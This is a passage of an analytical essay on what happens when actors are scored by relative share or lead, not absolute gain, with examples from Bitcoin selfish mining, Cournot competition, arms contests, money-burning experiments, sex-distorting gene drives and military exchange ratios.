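Eyal and Sirer calculated that if no other miners take the pool's side in a tie, the pool needs more than a third of all mining power to gain by hiding its blocks. If miners with half of the remaining power take its side, the threshold falls to a quarter. If all of them do, the pool never loses a block by hiding it, so a pool of any size can gain. Eyal and Sirer thought a pool could get close to this by planting many fake miners in the network to spread its blocks quickly. They proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would put the threshold at a quarter.

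A miner scored on the difference between its block count and the other miners' would start selfish mining with less computing power than one scored on its share. It gains whenever the others lose more blocks than it does. If no other miners build on its block in a tie, this happens once it has more than a quarter of the total power.

### The best strategy for raising a share

Eyal and Sirer's strategy follows a few fixed rules, and other strategies can do better. Sapirshtein and colleagues looked for the best strategy. The standard methods for solving decisions under uncertainty require rewards that add up over time, and a share does not add up this way.

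Their solution uses the same weighted sum as Dinkelbach's. They guess a share, ρ, and give the miner a reward of 1 − ρ for each of its own accepted blocks and −ρ for each accepted block from other miners. Existing software can solve the ordinary decision problem that results. The guess was too low if the best strategy's average reward is above zero, and too high if it is below. They then halve the range of possible guesses and try again, whereas Dinkelbach's method uses the latest ratio as the next guess.

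For the pool with 40% of the power, Eyal and Sirer's strategy has an average reward of zero when the guess is 0.484. Honest mining averages −0.084 per block found, even though it brings the pool more blocks before any change in difficulty.

The improvements were small. A miner that has a third of the power and wins no ties can raise its share from 33.3% to 33.7%, while Eyal and Sirer's rules only break even. At 47.5% of the power, the best strategy gets 80.2% of the blocks, compared with 78.3% under their rules. Sapirshtein and colleagues also prove that a miner with a fraction α of the power can't get more than α/(1 − α) of the blocks, because each of its blocks can displace at most one of the others'. At 40% of the power, this limit is two thirds.

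Much of the extra gain comes from continuing to mine a branch after it has fallen behind the public one. Eyal and Sirer's pool gives up its branch as soon as the public one is longer. In one of the best strategies for a miner with 35% of the power, the miner continues when its branch has one block and the public branch has two, and gives up only when the public branch has three. The miner risks wasting more of its own work, but if its branch overtakes the public one, it cancels more of the other miners' work.

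Choosing randomly between tied branches also worked slightly less well than Eyal and Sirer had hoped. Sapirshtein and colleagues found that miners with just over 23.2% of the mining power could still gain, because under this rule a miner who has fallen behind can catch up, publish late and still win half of the others' support.

The approach can be used beyond Bitcoin. In *Fully Automated Selfish Mining Analysis in Efficient Proof Systems Blockchains*, Chatterjee, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) apply a similar reduction to systems that allocate blocks according to disk space or coins held, and also find strategies that earn a larger share than honest mining.

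### Is share the right score?

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On Profitability of Selfish Mining*, object to the earlier work on the grounds that miners pay their electricity bills with coins, and the pool earns fewer coins during the attack described above. A miner's machines run at full capacity whether it hides blocks or publishes them, so its hourly costs are the same, and the more profitable strategy is the one that earns more revenue per hour. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco write that raising relative revenue by reducing one's own revenue "is not a sound strategy in general".

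They then prove that honest mining is the best strategy as long as the difficulty doesn't change. The core of the proof is that a miner's computers find blocks at a fixed average rate, and the miner can't collect rewards for more blocks than they find. An honest miner already collects rewards for all of its blocks, so hiding blocks can only reduce its rewards.

But the difficulty does change. With the 40% pool at work, only 0.705 blocks enter the chain every ten minutes, so the first 2,016 blocks take almost 20 days instead of 14. The software reacts as if computing power had left the network and makes the puzzle easier. Miners then find about 1.42 blocks every ten minutes, of which one enters the chain:

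| Accepted blocks per ten minutes | Everyone honest | Selfish mining, before the adjustment | Selfish mining, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Others | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Pool's share | 40% | 48.4% | 48.4% |

Before the adjustment, the pool's share is up by a fifth but its income is down by 15%. Afterwards, its income is also up by a fifth, because the total is back at one block every ten minutes and income is proportional to share. Eyal and Sirer gave this proportionality as their reason for measuring share, and Grunspan and Pérez-Marco prove that it holds after the adjustment. The two sides therefore agree about the long run, but the earlier papers left out the income the pool loses before the adjustment.

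By the time of the first adjustment, the 40% pool is about 169 blocks behind what honest mining would have earned it. It then gains about as many blocks on honest mining every two weeks, so it breaks even almost five weeks after it started. Smaller pools can take much longer. A miner with 10% of the power and 90% of the support in ties needs about ten weeks. This assumes that nobody responds in the meantime.

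Grunspan and Pérez-Marco call selfish mining an attack on the difficulty adjustment, and they suggest including orphans in the count. The software would then count as many blocks as before and keep the puzzle's difficulty unchanged. The 40% pool would still have 48.4% of the accepted blocks, but it would earn 0.34 blocks per ten minutes indefinitely.

Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *Incentive Attacks in BTC*, doubt that this settles the matter. They point out that selfish mining hurts honest miners more than the attacker per unit of computing power. In the case above, before the adjustment, the attacker loses 15% of its income and the others lose 39%. If mining is already only just profitable, honest miners leave first, which increases the attacker's fraction of the power. With orphans included in the count, Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formulas imply that if a little under a fifth of the others'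 power left, the attacker would have 45% of the remaining power and earn 0.41 blocks per ten minutes, slightly more than it earned honestly.

Whether this would happen depends on things that neither paper models in detail, especially the price of bitcoin. Doger and Ulukus assume that the market eventually settles at a point where the remaining honest miners cover their costs. The 40% pool would then earn about 41% more per unit of cost than those miners. But Doger and Ulukus also warn that an exodus of honest miners could bring the currency down, which would make the attacker's large share nearly worthless.

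### Short-term losses, and two attacks without them

Doger and Ulukus also calculate that, by the first adjustment, the 40% pool has lost the equivalent of about three days of its normal mining income, and the other miners nearly eight days of theirs. For many combinations of size and influence, the attacker is ahead within eight weeks. Strategies that raise the eventual share further tend to take a little longer to pay off, because they waste more blocks at the start.

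All these figures come from models and simulations. Doger and Ulukus say that people have rarely, if ever, seen selfish mining in practice, and that many researchers attribute this largely to the initial loss. That loss would not deter a miner that cared only about share, since its share is higher from the beginning. If the loss is what deters miners, that suggests they care about income.

The same paper describes an attack on mining pools that can avoid the loss. A pool's manager pays members according to the near-solutions they submit, which show how much work each has done. An attacker can join, submit near-solutions and hold back the full solutions that would earn the pool a reward, releasing one only when it can compete with an outsider's block. Meanwhile, the attacker collects part of the reward for blocks that other members find. In one example, an attacker with 20% of all computing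 power targets a small pool whose other members have 4%. It initially uses 5% of its power for the attack and earns slightly more than it would by mining honestly, even before any difficulty adjustment, although the network as a whole produces about 1% fewer blocks. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's proof doesn't cover this case, because the attacker receives part of the rewards for blocks it didn't find.

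A miner can also profit from the difficulty adjustment by temporarily leaving Bitcoin. Bitcoin Cash, a related currency, uses puzzles that the same machines can solve, and it adjusts their difficulty much faster. Suppose a miner with 10% of Bitcoin's computing power spends one adjustment period on Bitcoin Cash, returns once Bitcoin's puzzles have become easier, and keeps alternating. If the two currencies pay equally well at the start, the miner earns about 5% more than it would by staying on Bitcoin, according to Doger and Ulukus's formulas. Miners who never leave Bitcoin gain just as much per unit of computing power.

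However, the alternating miner's share of Bitcoin's blocks drops from 10% to 5%. An optimiser that maximises that share would reject this plan, even though it earns more and destroys nobody's work. With 40% of the mining power, the same optimiser would accept selfish mining, which loses money for weeks.

### Protocols tested under both scores

Part of the disagreement over whether Bitcoin gives miners good reasons to follow its rules comes from the choice of score. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* brings results for both kinds together, some of them from earlier papers. It asks whether a group of miners under one controller could gain more than an insignificant amount by breaking the rules while everyone else follows them:

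| System | Safe if the group wants more rewards? | Safe if it wants a larger share of rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin with fixed difficulty | Yes | No |
| Bitcoin with adjustable difficulty | No | No |
| FruitChain | Yes | Yes, if the group has less than half the miners |

With fixed difficulty, selfish mining raises a group's share but lowers its rewards, so whether the attack succeeds depends on which one is used to measure success. Once the difficulty can adjust, the attack raises both. FruitChain is an alternative design intended to keep each miner's rewards close to its fraction of the computing power, so a miner has little to gain by either measure from cancelling other miners' work. The proofs for FruitChain assume fixed difficulty and a group whose members and spending stay the same, so they don't show whether the design would still work with an adjustment like Bitcoin's.

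### When a higher share becomes a real gain

Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment turns an attacker's higher share into more income because it restores total block production without any work by the attacker. It makes the puzzle easier for every miner by the same factor, so the attacker keeps the share it gained while the total was down. If the extra blocks went mainly to the other miners, the recovery would undo the attack.

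The adjustment restores only the number of accepted blocks. In the 40% case, miners still discard almost 30% of the blocks they find and waste the electricity used on them. For the first 20 days, Bitcoin's users wait about 14 minutes for each block instead of ten. No rule in the software restores the price of a bitcoin if people lose confidence in it. The pool's 21% increase in coins would become a loss if the price fell by more than about 17%.

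Most markets have no such adjustment. The firm whose scare campaign cut its sales from 60 to 50 now has 62.5% of a market of 80. If the market returned to 100 and the firm kept that share, it would sell 62.5 units, more than the 60 it sold before the campaign. But frightened customers may never return, and those who do may choose another seller.

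## What happens when every party is scored against the others

So far, only one actor has been trying to raise its share. If its rivals also care about share, they too gain by shrinking the total, and everyone loses most of their reasons to cooperate.

With two parties, the shares add up to 100%, so one can rise only if the other falls, whatever happens to the total. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game. Chess is an example, since one player can win only if the other loses.

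Suppose two firms sell 50 units each, and a joint project would let each of them sell 150. If they cared about sales, both would sign. If they care only about share, neither gains from the project, because each has 50% before and after. If the project would instead leave them with sales of 160 and 140, the second firm would refuse, even though its sales would almost triple. No agreement can raise both firms' shares, so the only deals both would accept are those that leave their shares unchanged.

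The same is true of differences, because A − B and B − A always add to zero. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out that any two-player game becomes zero-sum once each player cares only about the gap between the two payoffs, however much the players could have gained together. This holds for two firms, two countries or two AI systems trained to beat each other.

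Ratios behave a little differently from shares when luck is involved. Suppose two parties hold equal amounts and toss a coin to decide who gets two thirds of the total. The winner's ratio is then 2 and the loser's is 0.5. Each party's average ratio is 1.25, up from 1 before the toss, so both would agree to the bet. Their average shares would stay at 50%.

### Why threats stop working

Suppose the leader has 60 units and the laggard has 40. The leader is considering an attack that would change the split to 70 and 30. The laggard threatens to respond by destroying nine tenths of what each side has left.

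If the leader cares about its own amount, the threat should deter it, because an attack followed by retaliation would leave it with 7 units instead of 60. If it cares only about share, it attacks, because it will then have 70% whether or not the laggard retaliates, compared with 60% if it doesn't attack. Retaliating would destroy 90 of the 100 units but leave the laggard's share at 30%, so the laggard neither gains nor loses by carrying out its threat.

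The laggard could instead threaten damage that falls more heavily on the leader, which would lower the leader's share. But deterrence also requires the leader to believe that the laggard will leave it alone if it doesn't attack. Anything that lowers the leader's share raises the laggard's, so a laggard that could cut the leader's share to 50% at any time would do so without waiting for an attack, and the leader would gain nothing by holding back. The threat can work only if the attack itself creates the chance to retaliate, for example by leaving the attacker exposed.

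Some concern for absolute amounts can restore deterrence, but a little may not be enough. Suppose the leader adds 0.1 percentage points to its score for every unit it holds. If it attacks and suffers the retaliation, it gains 10 points of share and loses 5.3 points for the 53 units it no longer holds, so it still attacks.

*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) models small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries, in which success relative to the others decides which preferences survive. The players that evolve fight in some cases where players who simply want as much as possible for themselves would accept a peaceful division of resources.

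These players care only about their share and are indifferent to the total, which does harm when getting what they want also destroys the total. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) studies an adversary that wants other people's total to be low, whatever their shares.

### Two firms that want to beat each other

Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 120 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and each firm chooses its output without knowing the other's choice. Economists call this a Cournot market.

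If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first earns q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂). For any given q₂, this profit is highest when q₁ is (120 − q₂)/2. The second firm's best choice follows the same rule, so both firms are making their best choice when each produces 40. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

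Now suppose each manager's bonus depends on how far the firm's profit exceeds its rival's. The first firm's lead is (q₁ − q₂)(120 − q₁ − q₂), which multiplies out to:

(120q₁ − q₁²) − (120q₂ − q₂²)

The first firm controls only the first bracket, which is largest when q₁ is 60. It therefore produces 60 whatever its rival does. The rival produces 60 for the same reason, so Q is 120, the price is zero and neither firm earns anything.

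The first increases in output reduce a firm's own profit very little. If one firm raises its output from 40 to 44, its own profit falls by 16, to 1,584, while its rival's falls by 160, to 1,440. The griefing factor is 10, as in the earlier example of miners who overspend on computing power.

Managers who care about their share of the two firms' profits also push the price towards zero. If the firms have no costs, each firm's share of profit equals its share of output, so it can raise its share by producing more as long as the price stays above zero. If the rival produces 40, a manager who wants a large lead in profit produces 60, while one who wants a large share produces almost 80. The second manager's firm then earns about two thirds of the total profit, but that total is close to zero.

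| What the managers want | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest combined profit | 30 and 30 | 60 | 1,800 and 1,800 |
| Their own profit | 40 and 40 | 40 | 1,600 and 1,600 |
| First wants a lead, second wants profit | 60 and 30 | 30 | 1,800 and 900 |
| Both want a lead | 60 and 60 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

If the rival firm seeks profit, a manager who wants only to beat it can earn more than one who wants profit. The rival cuts its output to 30 to protect the price, and the aggressive firm earns 1,800 instead of 1,600. An owner who cares only about money might therefore reward a manager for beating the competition. But if the other owner has already done so, a second aggressive manager earns nothing, while a profit-seeking one would earn 900.

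Two firms that compete repeatedly and want profit might keep their outputs at 30 for years, because each knows that cheating would start a price war. That threat doesn't deter firms that want only a lead over each other, because a price war that hurts both equally leaves the lead unchanged at zero.

However, the total that disappears here includes only the firms' profit. When the price falls from 40 to zero, the firms lose 3,200 between them, but buyers gain 4,000, measured by how much more they would have been willing to pay. Whether a shrinking total is bad depends on how it affects the people outside it. Arms races and scare campaigns have no comparable group that benefits.

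The loss is smaller when managers give less weight to the rival's profit. If each manager maximizes the firm's own profit minus half of the rival's, each firm produces 48, the price is 24, and each firm earns 1,152, which is 28% less than in the ordinary equilibrium.

### Selection and imitation

Firms can reach the same outcome even if none of them is trying to beat the others. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adapted a standard idea from evolutionary biology to small populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a newcomer with a different strategy can't displace it. In a small population, a stable strategy is partly "spiteful", because a player can do better than its competitors by lowering their payoffs as well as by raising its own. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

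The reason is the same as for a score that subtracts the rivals' average. Harming one competitor lowers that average less when there are more competitors. If pairs drawn from five firms competed in the 120 − Q market, each firm's stable output would be about 43.6 and its profit about 1,428, or 11% below the profit in the ordinary equilibrium.

Having more competitors doesn't help if all the firms sell in the same market, because extra output by one firm lowers the price for all of them. With any number of firms, the stable price equals the cost of producing one more unit, which is zero in this example.

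In 1997 the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that simple copying also drives the price down to the cost of an extra unit. Each firm in the model copies whichever firm earned the most last period, apart from an occasional random experiment. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) explain in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that while the price is above that cost, the firm with the largest output always earns the most, so the others copy it.

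In the market above, the firm that moved from 40 to 44 earned less than before but more than its rival. The rival sees that the first firm earned 1,584 while it earned only 1,440, so it moves to 44 too, and both then earn 1,408. Each firm followed a rule that seemed sensible, and each now earns 192 less than it did at the start. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends Vega-Redondo's result to other situations, including sharing a fishery or similar common resource and spending money to compete for a prize.

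Apesteguia and colleagues tested this with 45 people in groups of three over 60 rounds. As before, the price was 120 − Q and there were no costs. Each person chose an output between 20 and 40. The group would earn the most if all three chose 20, be in equilibrium if all three chose 30, and earn nothing if all three chose 40. They weren't told how their payoffs were determined, but after each round they saw what the other two had chosen and earned. The average output was about 34, the most common choice was 40, and profits were about 40% below the equilibrium level.

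Vega-Redondo's prediction no longer holds if one firm has even a slightly lower fixed cost, because others may copy that firm's choices even though its higher profit comes from its lower cost. Simulations suggested that such a cost difference would raise profits by more than 35%. But when Apesteguia and colleagues gave one member of each group a hidden bonus, people competed just as hard as they did without it.

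I wouldn't count this as evidence that people like winning. The participants had been told almost nothing about the market, so copying the most successful person was a reasonable way to try to make money. Friedman, Huck and colleagues also found that people were attracted to imitation only at first. Determining whether real firms give up profit for market share requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

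### Guns versus butter

In the 120 − Q market, the firms ruin each other only if they care about relative profit or copy the highest earner. In some contests, players who care only about their own gain also waste a lot, because the rules divide the winnings by share.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven analyse one such contest. Two players each have resources of R and decide how much to put into arms, g₁ and g₂. The rest produces butter. They then divide all the butter in proportion to their arms, so the first player gets:

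g₁/(g₁ + g₂) × (2R − g₁ − g₂)

If neither player arms, they split the butter equally.

If R is 100 and neither player arms, each gets 100 units of butter. But if one player spends a single unit on arms while the other spends none, it takes all of the remaining 199. Each therefore has a reason to arm, and the only equilibrium is for both to spend 50. Half of all resources then go into arms, and each player still gets half of the butter, which is now only 50 units.

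These players care about their share only because it determines how much butter they get. That gives them a reason to stop at 50, since more arms would leave too little butter to divide. Players whose goal was to have more butter than their opponent would have no such reason. Whenever the two were equally armed with less than 100, either could take the lead by arming slightly more. By the formula above, both would put everything into arms and there would be no butter.

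| What each player does | Arms each | Butter each |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't arm | 0 | 100 |
| Maximises the butter it is sure to get | 41.4 | 58.6 |
| Maximises its butter, given the other's arms | 50 | 50 |
| Maximises its lead in butter | 100 | 0 |

The second row describes worst-case play, which game theorists call maximin. The player assumes that the opponent will do whatever hurts it most, which here means spending all 100 on arms. The player's best response is to spend 41.4, which guarantees it about 17 units of butter. If both players reason this way, each spends only 41.4 on arms and gets 58.6 units of butter.

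Fearing a rival and wanting to beat it can therefore have opposite effects. The contrast is even sharper in the 120 − Q market if neither firm can produce more than 60. A firm that expects the worst assumes its rival will produce 60, so it produces 30. If both firms do this, they earn 1,800 each, as much as if they had colluded. If both instead want to beat each other, they produce 60 each and earn nothing.

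Worst-case play isn't usually this successful. Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which each player has three options and no two outcomes are equally good. A third of these games have exactly one equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. In those games, worst-case play by both sides led to the same result as the equilibrium 73% of the time, a better result for both 4% of the time and a worse result for both 23% of the time.

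Wanting a lead doesn't always leave both players worse off. In another example, two players earned 5.95 when each secured the best lead they could guarantee, compared with 5.75 in equilibrium. A constant-sum score removes the players' reason to look for joint gains, but they may still find some by chance.

### Paying to burn other people's money

Economists have let people destroy one another's money in the laboratory to find out whether they care about relative standing itself. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes*, ran such an experiment with 116 people in groups of four. They first earned money by betting. Two people in each group, chosen by alphabetical order, could bet more in each round and also received a gift, and everyone knew this. The favoured pair had about £11 each on average, and the others had about £6.

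Each person could then anonymously "burn" the others' money, at a price of 2p to 25p per pound. Nobody could gain money by doing this, but 62.5% of participants burned some, and the average person lost 48.7% of their earnings. The price had no clear effect on whether people burned money, although they burned less at 25p.

Most people burned more of the richest group members' money than of anyone else's. This fits a dislike of inequality or of being behind, but not a simple wish for a larger share, because burning a pound of the poorest person's money raises your share exactly as much as burning a pound of the richest person's. Zizzo and Oswald say their results contradict a well-known theory in which people care about their own share but not about how the rest is divided.

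People also cared how others had got their money. Those who had received no gift burned gifts much more heavily than winnings from bets. Those who had received a gift did the reverse, perhaps because they expected an attack. One wrote afterwards that they had burned the other players' money first because "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players".

In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed this last motive by putting only one randomly chosen person's decisions into effect. If your decisions counted, nobody else's did, so there was no point in retaliating in advance. Almost 50% of people still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings. About three quarters burned richer people at least as much as poorer ones. This is probably the best evidence here that many people will pay to change their standing relative to others, although fairness could still explain some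 of the burning.

These prices are also low. A party that cares only about its lead over one rival would pay up to a pound to destroy a pound of the rival's money. The experiments show that many people will pay 25p, but not how many would pay close to a pound.

### Destruction for its own sake

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008), Abbink and Sadrieh paid 40 students at Tilburg University, in fixed, anonymous pairs, to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's money, free of charge and with no benefit to themselves. Both members of a pair had the same expected earnings, so inequality can't easily explain the results.

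In one version, the partner could see exactly what had happened, and students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions, mostly stopping after the early rounds. In the other, a random loss of up to €1.60 made it hard to tell how much damage the partner had done, and students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions. Those who had earned little, and so were probably behind, didn't destroy noticeably more than the rest.

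Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty. They also consider a wish for higher relative standing and retaliation in advance against a partner who might be nasty too. Relative standing can't fully explain the destruction. Destroying money was free, so anyone with even a slight preference for a bigger lead had a reason to destroy the full 80 cents whenever they thought they could get away with it. But in about 60% of the hidden decisions, students destroyed nothing.

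Guilt may keep some people from reducing others' money. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), two people with equal amounts could pay to reduce each other's money. They did so significantly more often when the other person might lose the money anyway, even though this gave them no strategic reason to destroy it.

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combines 95 studies covering 24,086 participants. People destroyed others' money in about 30% of cases, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum allowed. They destroyed money less often when the procedure for handing it out was fair. Karakostas and colleagues expected inequality to lead to more destruction, but it didn't consistently do so. That weakens the case for envy as a general explanation, although the studies differ so much that an effect could be hard to detect.

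### Sabotage for a prize

People competing in a tournament may sabotage one another even if they don't care about relative standing for its own sake. Edward Lazear analysed such sabotage in 1989 as a problem for employers who reward workers for outperforming their colleagues. If the better of two workers gets a bonus, spoiling one of the other's units adds as much to a worker's lead as producing one more, so a worker who cares only about the bonus will do whichever is easier.

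Karakostas and colleagues describe two kinds of contest experiment. In one, people compete at a task for a prize and can then under-report one another's scores. In the other, they act as employees who pay for effort, which raises their own output, and for sabotage, which lowers everyone else's. People destroyed something about 20 percentage points more often in these contests than in the money-burning and joy-of-destruction experiments, but the prize can explain much of that difference. When Karakostas and colleagues subtracted the sabotage that a purely self-interested competitor would choose in the employee experiments, the amounts destroyed in contests were not clearly larger than in the non-contest experiments.

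Like the players in guns versus butter, the saboteurs want an absolute amount of money but receive it according to relative performance. An employer could therefore reduce this kind of sabotage by changing the bonus, though that would do much less to stop someone who enjoys seeing a colleague fail.

### A gene that spreads as its population dies out

A gene spreads when its share of the copies in a population rises, even if the population is shrinking. Genes that distort the sex ratio can keep spreading until the population goes extinct.

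Male fruit flies have an X and a Y chromosome, and normally about half of their sperm carry each. According to the University of Exeter's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction*, some *Drosophila pseudoobscura* males have an X chromosome that kills all the sperm carrying a Y. These males have only daughters, and every daughter inherits the chromosome, so it becomes more common while males become scarcer. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed mathematically that a chromosome that is always inherited in this way drives its population extinct. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* reproduces that result, with the population growing briefly before it collapses.

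In the laboratory, the chromosome wiped out fly populations within nine generations when researchers allowed females to mate only once, according to the University of Exeter. *Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010) reports that mating with several males protects a population. A likely reason is that a male with the chromosome loses half of his sperm, which puts him at a disadvantage when his sperm compete with another male's.

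*A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* (Simoni, Hammond and colleagues, 2020) describes a genetic construct designed to destroy mosquito populations. One part copies the construct from one chromosome to its partner, so at least 96% of a carrier's offspring inherit it instead of the usual 50%. Another part cuts up the X chromosome while sperm are forming, so about 93% of a male carrier's offspring are male.

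Researchers released carriers of a genetic construct into four cages of 600 mosquitoes. The construct started at 2.5% of the gene copies in two cages and at 25% in the other two. It reached 100% in all four within 4 to 12 generations. Egg production fell as females disappeared, and all four populations died out. This happened in generations 5 and 6 in the cages that started at 25%, and in generations 9 and 13 in the cages that started at 2.5%.

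The shortage of females was only one cause. The construct also disrupts a gene that females need, so females with two copies of the construct are sterile. It spreads mainly by copying itself, whereas the fruit-fly chromosome spreads by eliminating sons. The flies therefore show more clearly how a gene can gain share through the same process that destroys its population.

A wild population may be harder to eliminate than a caged one. *Anopheles homing suppression drive candidates exhibit unexpected performance differences in simulations* models the same construct in mosquitoes spread over an area. In these simulations, the construct often failed to eliminate the population, and mosquitoes with and without it coexisted in an unstable balance.

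## War: exchange ratios, surviving forces and the postwar balance

Military analysts often score a battle by its loss exchange ratio, which is the enemy's losses divided by one's own. They also use the ratio of surviving forces, which is one's own survivors divided by the enemy's. If an army of 100 loses 10 soldiers and kills 20 of an enemy's 60, its exchange ratio is 2. The ratio of surviving forces is 90 to 40, or 2.25, up from 1.67 before the battle.

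The exchange ratio leaves out how many soldiers each side had. An exchange ratio of 2 raises an army's ratio of surviving forces only if the enemy started with less than twice as many soldiers. Suppose an army of 60 loses 10 soldiers and kills 20 of an enemy's 150. Its exchange ratio is 2, but its size falls from 40% of the enemy's to 38%.

The exchange ratio also doesn't depend on the size of the losses, so losing one soldier to kill two gives the same ratio as losing 100,000 to kill 200,000. This can make a commander too cautious as well as too reckless. Suppose two armies of 100 meet, and one kills 40 soldiers and loses 10, for an exchange ratio of 4. If it fights on, killing 30 more and losing 10 more, its exchange ratio drops to 3.5, although the ratio of its surviving forces to the enemy's rises from 1.5 to 2.7. A commander who wanted the best exchange ratio would have stopped after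 the first 10 losses.

### Lanchester's square law

In Lanchester's model, which assumes aimed fire from a distance, the larger army can lose soldiers while both the ratio and the difference between its size and the smaller army's grow. If two equally skilled armies have A and B soldiers, and each soldier kills k enemies a minute, A falls by kB a minute and B falls by kA.

The rate of change of A² is 2A times the rate of change of A, which comes to −2kAB. The rate for B² is also −2kAB. The two squares therefore fall at the same speed, which is why A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. For 100 soldiers against 60, it is 10,000 minus 3,600, or 6,400. When the smaller army is down to 30, the larger one has the square root of 6,400 + 900, or about 85:

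| Smaller army | Larger army | Ratio | Difference | Total | Larger army's exchange ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 1.67 | 40 | 160 | – |
| 45 | 91.8 | 2.04 | 46.8 | 136.8 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 85.4 | 2.85 | 55.4 | 115.4 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 81.4 | 5.43 | 66.4 | 96.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 80 | undefined | 80 | 80 | 3.0 |

By the third row, the larger army has lost about 15 soldiers, and both its ratio and its lead have improved. It kills A/B enemies for each soldier it loses, a rate that starts at 1.67 and rises as the battle continues. It needs to kill more than one enemy per loss to increase its lead, and more than 0.6 to increase its ratio. It therefore gains on both measures from the start, and the gain per soldier lost grows over time.

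The ratio and the difference can disagree if the smaller army has better weapons. Suppose each of its 60 soldiers kills twice as fast. At first the larger army loses six soldiers for every five it kills, and its lead shrinks from 40 to about 37. Its ratio still rises, reaching 2 when the armies are down to about 75 and 37. From then on the lead grows too, and the larger army wins with 53 survivors. In Lanchester's model, the ratio always rises for the army that would win a fight to the finish. This is an advantage over the difference, which in this case makes the eventual winner look as if it is losing early in the battle.

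Lanchester's separate law for hand-to-hand fighting assumes that each soldier can fight only one enemy at a time. Equally skilled armies then lose equal numbers, so the ratio of the larger army to the smaller rises while the larger army's numerical lead stays the same, as in the scare campaign.

### Exchange ratios in Indochina and Vietnam

Unlike the armies in these examples, real armies can recruit and can give up. In two wars in Vietnam, the side with the better exchange ratio lost.

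A Viet Minh leader (accounts name either Ho Chi Minh or Vo Nguyen Giap) reportedly warned the French that they could kill ten of his men for each one they lost and he would still win. He was claiming a break-even ratio of ten to one. Before France withdrew in 1954, the Viet Minh lost about three people for every one on the French side, by one estimate that counts the dead, wounded and captured.

In Vietnam, American commanders used the number of enemy dead as a main measure of progress. Guenter Lewy, in his 1978 history *America in Vietnam*, estimated that about 444,000 communist soldiers and 282,000 American and allied soldiers died between 1965 and 1974, an exchange ratio of about 1.6. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put military deaths on the communist side at 1.1 million for the longer period from 1954 to 1975, which would bring the ratio closer to 4. This uncertainty is a problem for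 anyone who uses the exchange ratio to run a war. Lewy thought that about a third of the people American forces had reported as enemy dead may have been civilians, and counting them would have raised the reported ratio.

The American side lost even though both ratios favoured it. The communist side kept replacing its dead. The United States had a far larger population and could also have replaced its losses, but the American public grew less and less willing to accept them. Each side was comparing its losses with what it was prepared to bear, which the exchange ratio does not measure.

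### One artillery problem, four scores

Researchers in the 1970s worked out how much the choice of score changes a battle plan. In *An Allocation Problem of Support Fire in Combat as a Differential Game* (1973), Kawara modelled artillery that supports an infantry advance and can fire at either the enemy's artillery or its infantry. The score was the ratio of the two sides' infantry when they met. Kawara found that the guns should fire at the enemy's artillery first, then switch to its infantry at a time that doesn't depend on the size of the forces, as long as neither side's artillery can be wiped out too early.

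In *Determining the Class of Payoffs That Yield Force-Level-Independent Optimal Fire-Support Strategies* (1977), James Taylor replied that Kawara had chosen essentially the only type of score that leads to this result. Other measures of infantry superiority that seem equivalent produce plans with a different structure.

Taylor and Brown, in *An Examination of the Effects of the Criterion Functional* (1978), then solved a single problem under four scores. Two infantry units advance for 30 minutes, each towards its own group of defenders. The defenders shoot at them throughout, and the attackers' own fire on the move is too weak to matter. The attackers' artillery can fire at either group of defenders or divide its fire between them, but has to stop when the infantry arrive. The four scores are:

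- the difference between the worth of the surviving attackers and that of the surviving defenders, where each soldier has a fixed worth
- the ratio of those two worths
- the ratio of the worth each side has lost
- the sum of the two local force ratios (attackers divided by defenders in each place), with a weight on each

The first three scores lead to the same plan if the commander values defenders in proportion to how quickly they destroy the attackers' worth. In the numerical example, all attackers have the same worth, and each defender kills 0.020 attackers a minute in the first group and 0.015 in the second. The guns can reduce the first group by about 6% a minute or the second by about 5%. They should fire only at the first group as long as it has more than 62.5% as many defenders as the second. Once it falls to that level, they should aim 45% of their fire at the first group and 55%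 at the second, which keeps the ratio between the groups constant.

This plan also saves the most attackers, because the formulas give the same answer if enemy survivors are given no value. A commander who values defenders this way can therefore protect the infantry and improve the ratio with the same plan.

The difference and the ratio lead to different plans when the commander values one group more highly than its killing power justifies. Suppose an attacker is worth 15, a defender in the first group 4 and one in the second group 1.5. Defenders in the first group kill a third faster than those in the second but count for almost three times as much. The commander should then follow the earlier plan for most of the advance but aim all fire at the first group at the end, even if that leaves the second group free to kill more attackers. For battles that end with 200 attackers in each unit and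 50 defenders in the second group, this final phase lasts 7.93 minutes if the score is the difference and 11.37 minutes if it is the ratio.

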